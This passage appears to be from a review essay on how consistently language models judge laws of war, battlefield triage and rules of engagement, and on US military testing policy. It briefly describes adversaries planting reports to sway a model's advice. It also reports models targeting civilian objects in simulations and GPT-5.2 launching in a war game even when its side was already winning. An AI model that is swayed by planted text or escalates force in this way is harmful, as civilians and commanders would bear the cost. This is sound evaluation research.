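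Military lawyers have to decide whether an act breaks the laws of war, and the answer should rarely depend on which country committed it. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested whether language models meet this standard, using 61 invented scenarios of war crimes, aggression and other violations. They wrote each scenario for two countries and swapped the attacker and the target. Seven openly available models classified the act under international law, rated its severity and argued for each side. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unevenly they treated the two countries.

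All seven models treated countries less evenly when they were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than when they were invented or were pairs such as France and Germany, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Compared with only rewording the opening sentence, swapping the countries added 1.24 points for those in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the others. The names therefore had an effect beyond that of ordinary rewording, but the models' total scores of 2.9 to 5.0 greatly overstate it.

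Three of the models were more uneven in legal classification than in the other three tasks. However, the score also counts differences in tone and depth of argument, so it does not show how often the legal conclusion changed. Part of the unevenness came from models rejecting the scenario's premise. In 22.3% of the pairs in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected it for one country but not the other. Some differences could also be legitimate, since not every country has joined the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

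*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested targeting decisions by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 against international law in 90 simulated conflicts. All three models targeted civilian objects, which the law protects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%.

### Battlefield triage

In the Moment, a program run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, is the largest research effort on battlefield triage, and it deliberately makes a model's decisions depend on its instructions. Its manager, Matt Turek, described difficult decisions as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree and which have no correct answer (DARPA, 2023). Researchers in the program adjust a system to match a particular medic's priorities, then test whether the medic is more willing to delegate decisions to it.

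The priorities include how much weight to give a patient's blame for the situation, a patient's membership of the medic's own unit, and the medic's safety. An earlier dataset, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), covers similar attributes, such as fairness and following protocol. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example with an injured thief and an injured person who had tried to stop the theft. The model first chose to treat the thief, whose injuries were worse. When it was told to give weight to what people deserve, it chose the other patient.

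Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one contractor's system, in which the model only rates how well each option reflects the chosen priorities and a fixed formula then selects the option closest to the target. This removes one source of variation, but the ratings can still change with the wording.

In McVay, de Visser and colleagues' *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, 64 military medical staff chose between an adjusted system and an unadjusted one, and preferred the adjusted one in 85% of choices. Participants' trust in a system correlated only weakly (about 0.22) with how well it matched their priorities, so the match explained roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Britain ran a similar trial in October 2025, in which participants learned only afterwards that the decisions came from AI, according to Dstl's *Military medics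 trial AI for the battlefield*.

These results concern trust, and a medic can trust a system even if it would give a different answer next time. They also make it harder to say which details are irrelevant. Whether a patient is to blame should not affect triage in a civilian hospital, but here the user can give blame more weight. The First Geneva Convention limits such settings by allowing only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first. A preference for one's own unit might be acceptable as a tie-breaker between patients with comparable injuries, which is how the British trial used it. A model would break the rule if it passed over a more badly wounded enemy for the reason it gave in the thief example.

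### Three premises from civilian evidence

There is still little direct evidence from military settings, so the clinical and legal studies matter if their findings carry over. The argument that they do assumes that armed forces use the same general models, that the models also make judgments from written reports there, and that the effects come from how models process text, whatever the subject.

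There is good evidence that the military uses the same models. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal in August 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through a platform called Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. But a military product adds its own instructions, documents and tools to the prompt. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the base model, so testers have to examine the complete system.

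Some military tasks resemble the clinical and legal ones more than others. An officer who asks for a legal opinion or a comparison of plans gives the model text, much as a judge or doctor would. Other military AI works from sensor data. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, describes Maven as a project that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. If a language model then summarises those detections, its summary can contain the detection program's mistakes as well as its own, and the studies of written cases do not measure detection mistakes.

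Run-to-run instability is the strongest support for a common cause, because rounding and nearly tied tokens affect a model's output on any subject. Framing effects also occur across subjects. Zhang and colleagues found them in scenarios about health, money, careers and consumer rights, and the effects persisted when they rewrote the scenarios in a conversational style.

The size and direction of an effect carry over much less reliably. Two similar medical studies, one of stomach complaints and the other of dizziness, found opposite shifts for homeless patients. Results can also fail to carry over within one field. In the nuclear tests, GLM and Gemini both refused to cooperate on arms control in about 70% of answers, but only GLM was among the most forceful models in a crisis. A planner can therefore expect wording to affect some military advice, but cannot apply a flip rate from a hospital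 study to a decision about a strike.

### Conditions that make the problem worse

Patients rarely try to mislead a triage chatbot, but an enemy has strong reasons to mislead a model that informs military decisions. The enemy can plant reports, stage events for a drone to film or feed a rumour to an informant. A relative's remark can shift triage advice in borderline cases, and a planted comment that a convoy looks harmless could shift military advice in the same way. If the armed forces use a model that is also sold to the public, the enemy can test many phrasings on the public version first. When a party in court picks a favourable phrasing, the other side can ask to see the prompt, but a commander may never learn that someone worded a report to influence the model.

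Models are hard to test on rare events. If a model fails in 1% of crises of some kind, testers need 299 independent cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A large hospital could collect that many emergency cases quickly. A navy may never have faced 299 comparable confrontations, so its testers would have to invent most of them. Running one scenario 299 times shows how much the model's responses vary on that scenario but little about how it would respond to others.

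Many military judgments also lack a known right answer. Labeling violent events is one exception. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) compares models' labels for events in Nigeria and Cameroon with those in ACLED, a database of armed conflict. Testers cannot grade advice on whether to send a warship this way, because they cannot know what the rejected option would have led to. They can still use reruns and counterfactual pairs to find inconsistent advice, but these tests will not reveal advice that is consistently bad.

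### Standard reports and trained users

Fixed reporting formats should reduce wording effects in military work. Soldiers learn to report under set headings, such as the size, activity and location of an enemy unit, so two observers of the same event will produce more similar texts than two patients with the same illness. But forms can lose facts, as the medical experiment with a fixed data form showed, and they are most likely to lack a heading for unexpected details.

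Training users to write prompts may help less than it seems. In the disaster triage study by Franc and colleagues, five specialists in disaster medicine independently wrote the nine prompts, yet GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 47% to 72% depending on the prompt. Only 27 of the 391 patients received the same colour in all 90 answers. The prompt with the most consistent answers was also one of the least accurate, at 54%, so consistency would have been a poor basis for choosing a prompt.

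An organisation could instead give everyone one approved prompt, but everyone would then share its mistakes, and the reports would still vary in wording.

### Rules of engagement

Armed forces also have written rules on when soldiers may use force. GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident case suggests that a model could apply such rules more consistently than people do. Fear, anger and exhaustion affect soldiers' judgment, but a model would not give a restriction less weight after many hours of work.

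That record came from a file in which both sides accepted the facts. Disputes under rules of engagement, however, are often about a fact, such as whether a driver who fails to stop is attacking or has not understood the signal. Even if a model applies the rule correctly, its decision can depend on whether the report says that the car "accelerated toward the checkpoint" or "did not slow down".

A model can also fail by following its instructions exactly. In Touchent's game, where the instructions rewarded only victory, GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run, even when its side was already winning and had no need to. This is less alarming than it sounds, since the prompt described a game with no civilians. Still, the Claude models often held back under the same instructions, and in Japanese they cited moral costs that the prompt had left out.

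People have sometimes prevented disasters by questioning a procedure rather than simply following it. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported it as a malfunction, because he thought a real attack was unlikely to involve so few missiles. A model instructed to pass on every confirmed warning might not have checked whether such an attack was plausible.

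The legal experiments, however, give reason not to trust every human departure from a rule. Many judges who departed from the expected law had confused the dates, and sympathy for a defendant may have influenced others. A soldier who ignores a rule may likewise have noticed something important or made a mistake. Commanders could have a model state what the rule requires and let a person decide whether to depart from it. That person would need the original reports as well as the model's summary.

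### What the Pentagon requires

US testing policy does not yet set a consistency standard for language models. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI systems, excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures mature. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers earlier stages of development, lists unpredictable outputs and sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons why traditional comprehensive testing no longer works for many AI components, but it leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions.

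The US military already uses language models. ChatGPT was approved for unclassified military work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). A security test checks whether outsiders can steal data or take control, so a model can pass it and still give different advice to two officers who ask the same question.

In December 2025, Congress enacted a defence law that creates a team to assess AI models and requires the team to assess major systems by 2028 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). Lawfare reports that the assessment framework must include testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The testing procedures could cover consistency, but consistency is not among the law's main headings.

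The department may lack the staff to do this well. Its January 2026 strategy puts speed first, and it reported 378 uses of AI as of February, according to GAO. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten positions that month.

Testers could reuse much of the method. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the options, varying the countries and checking whether the listed options leave out answers that a model would give. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation instead. Jensen and colleagues do not say how much consistency is enough.

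Franc and colleagues applied thresholds from industrial quality control to triage. Under these, a measuring tool is fit for general use if the tool and its users cause less than 10% of the variation in its readings, and for low-risk use if they cause 10% to 30%. The figure for GPT-4 was a little under 20%, and they still judged it unfit for disaster triage. The percentage also depends on the test cases, because a set with very different patients increases the total variation and so reduces the tool's share. An armed force that adopted such a limit would have to settle on the test cases before choosing the number.
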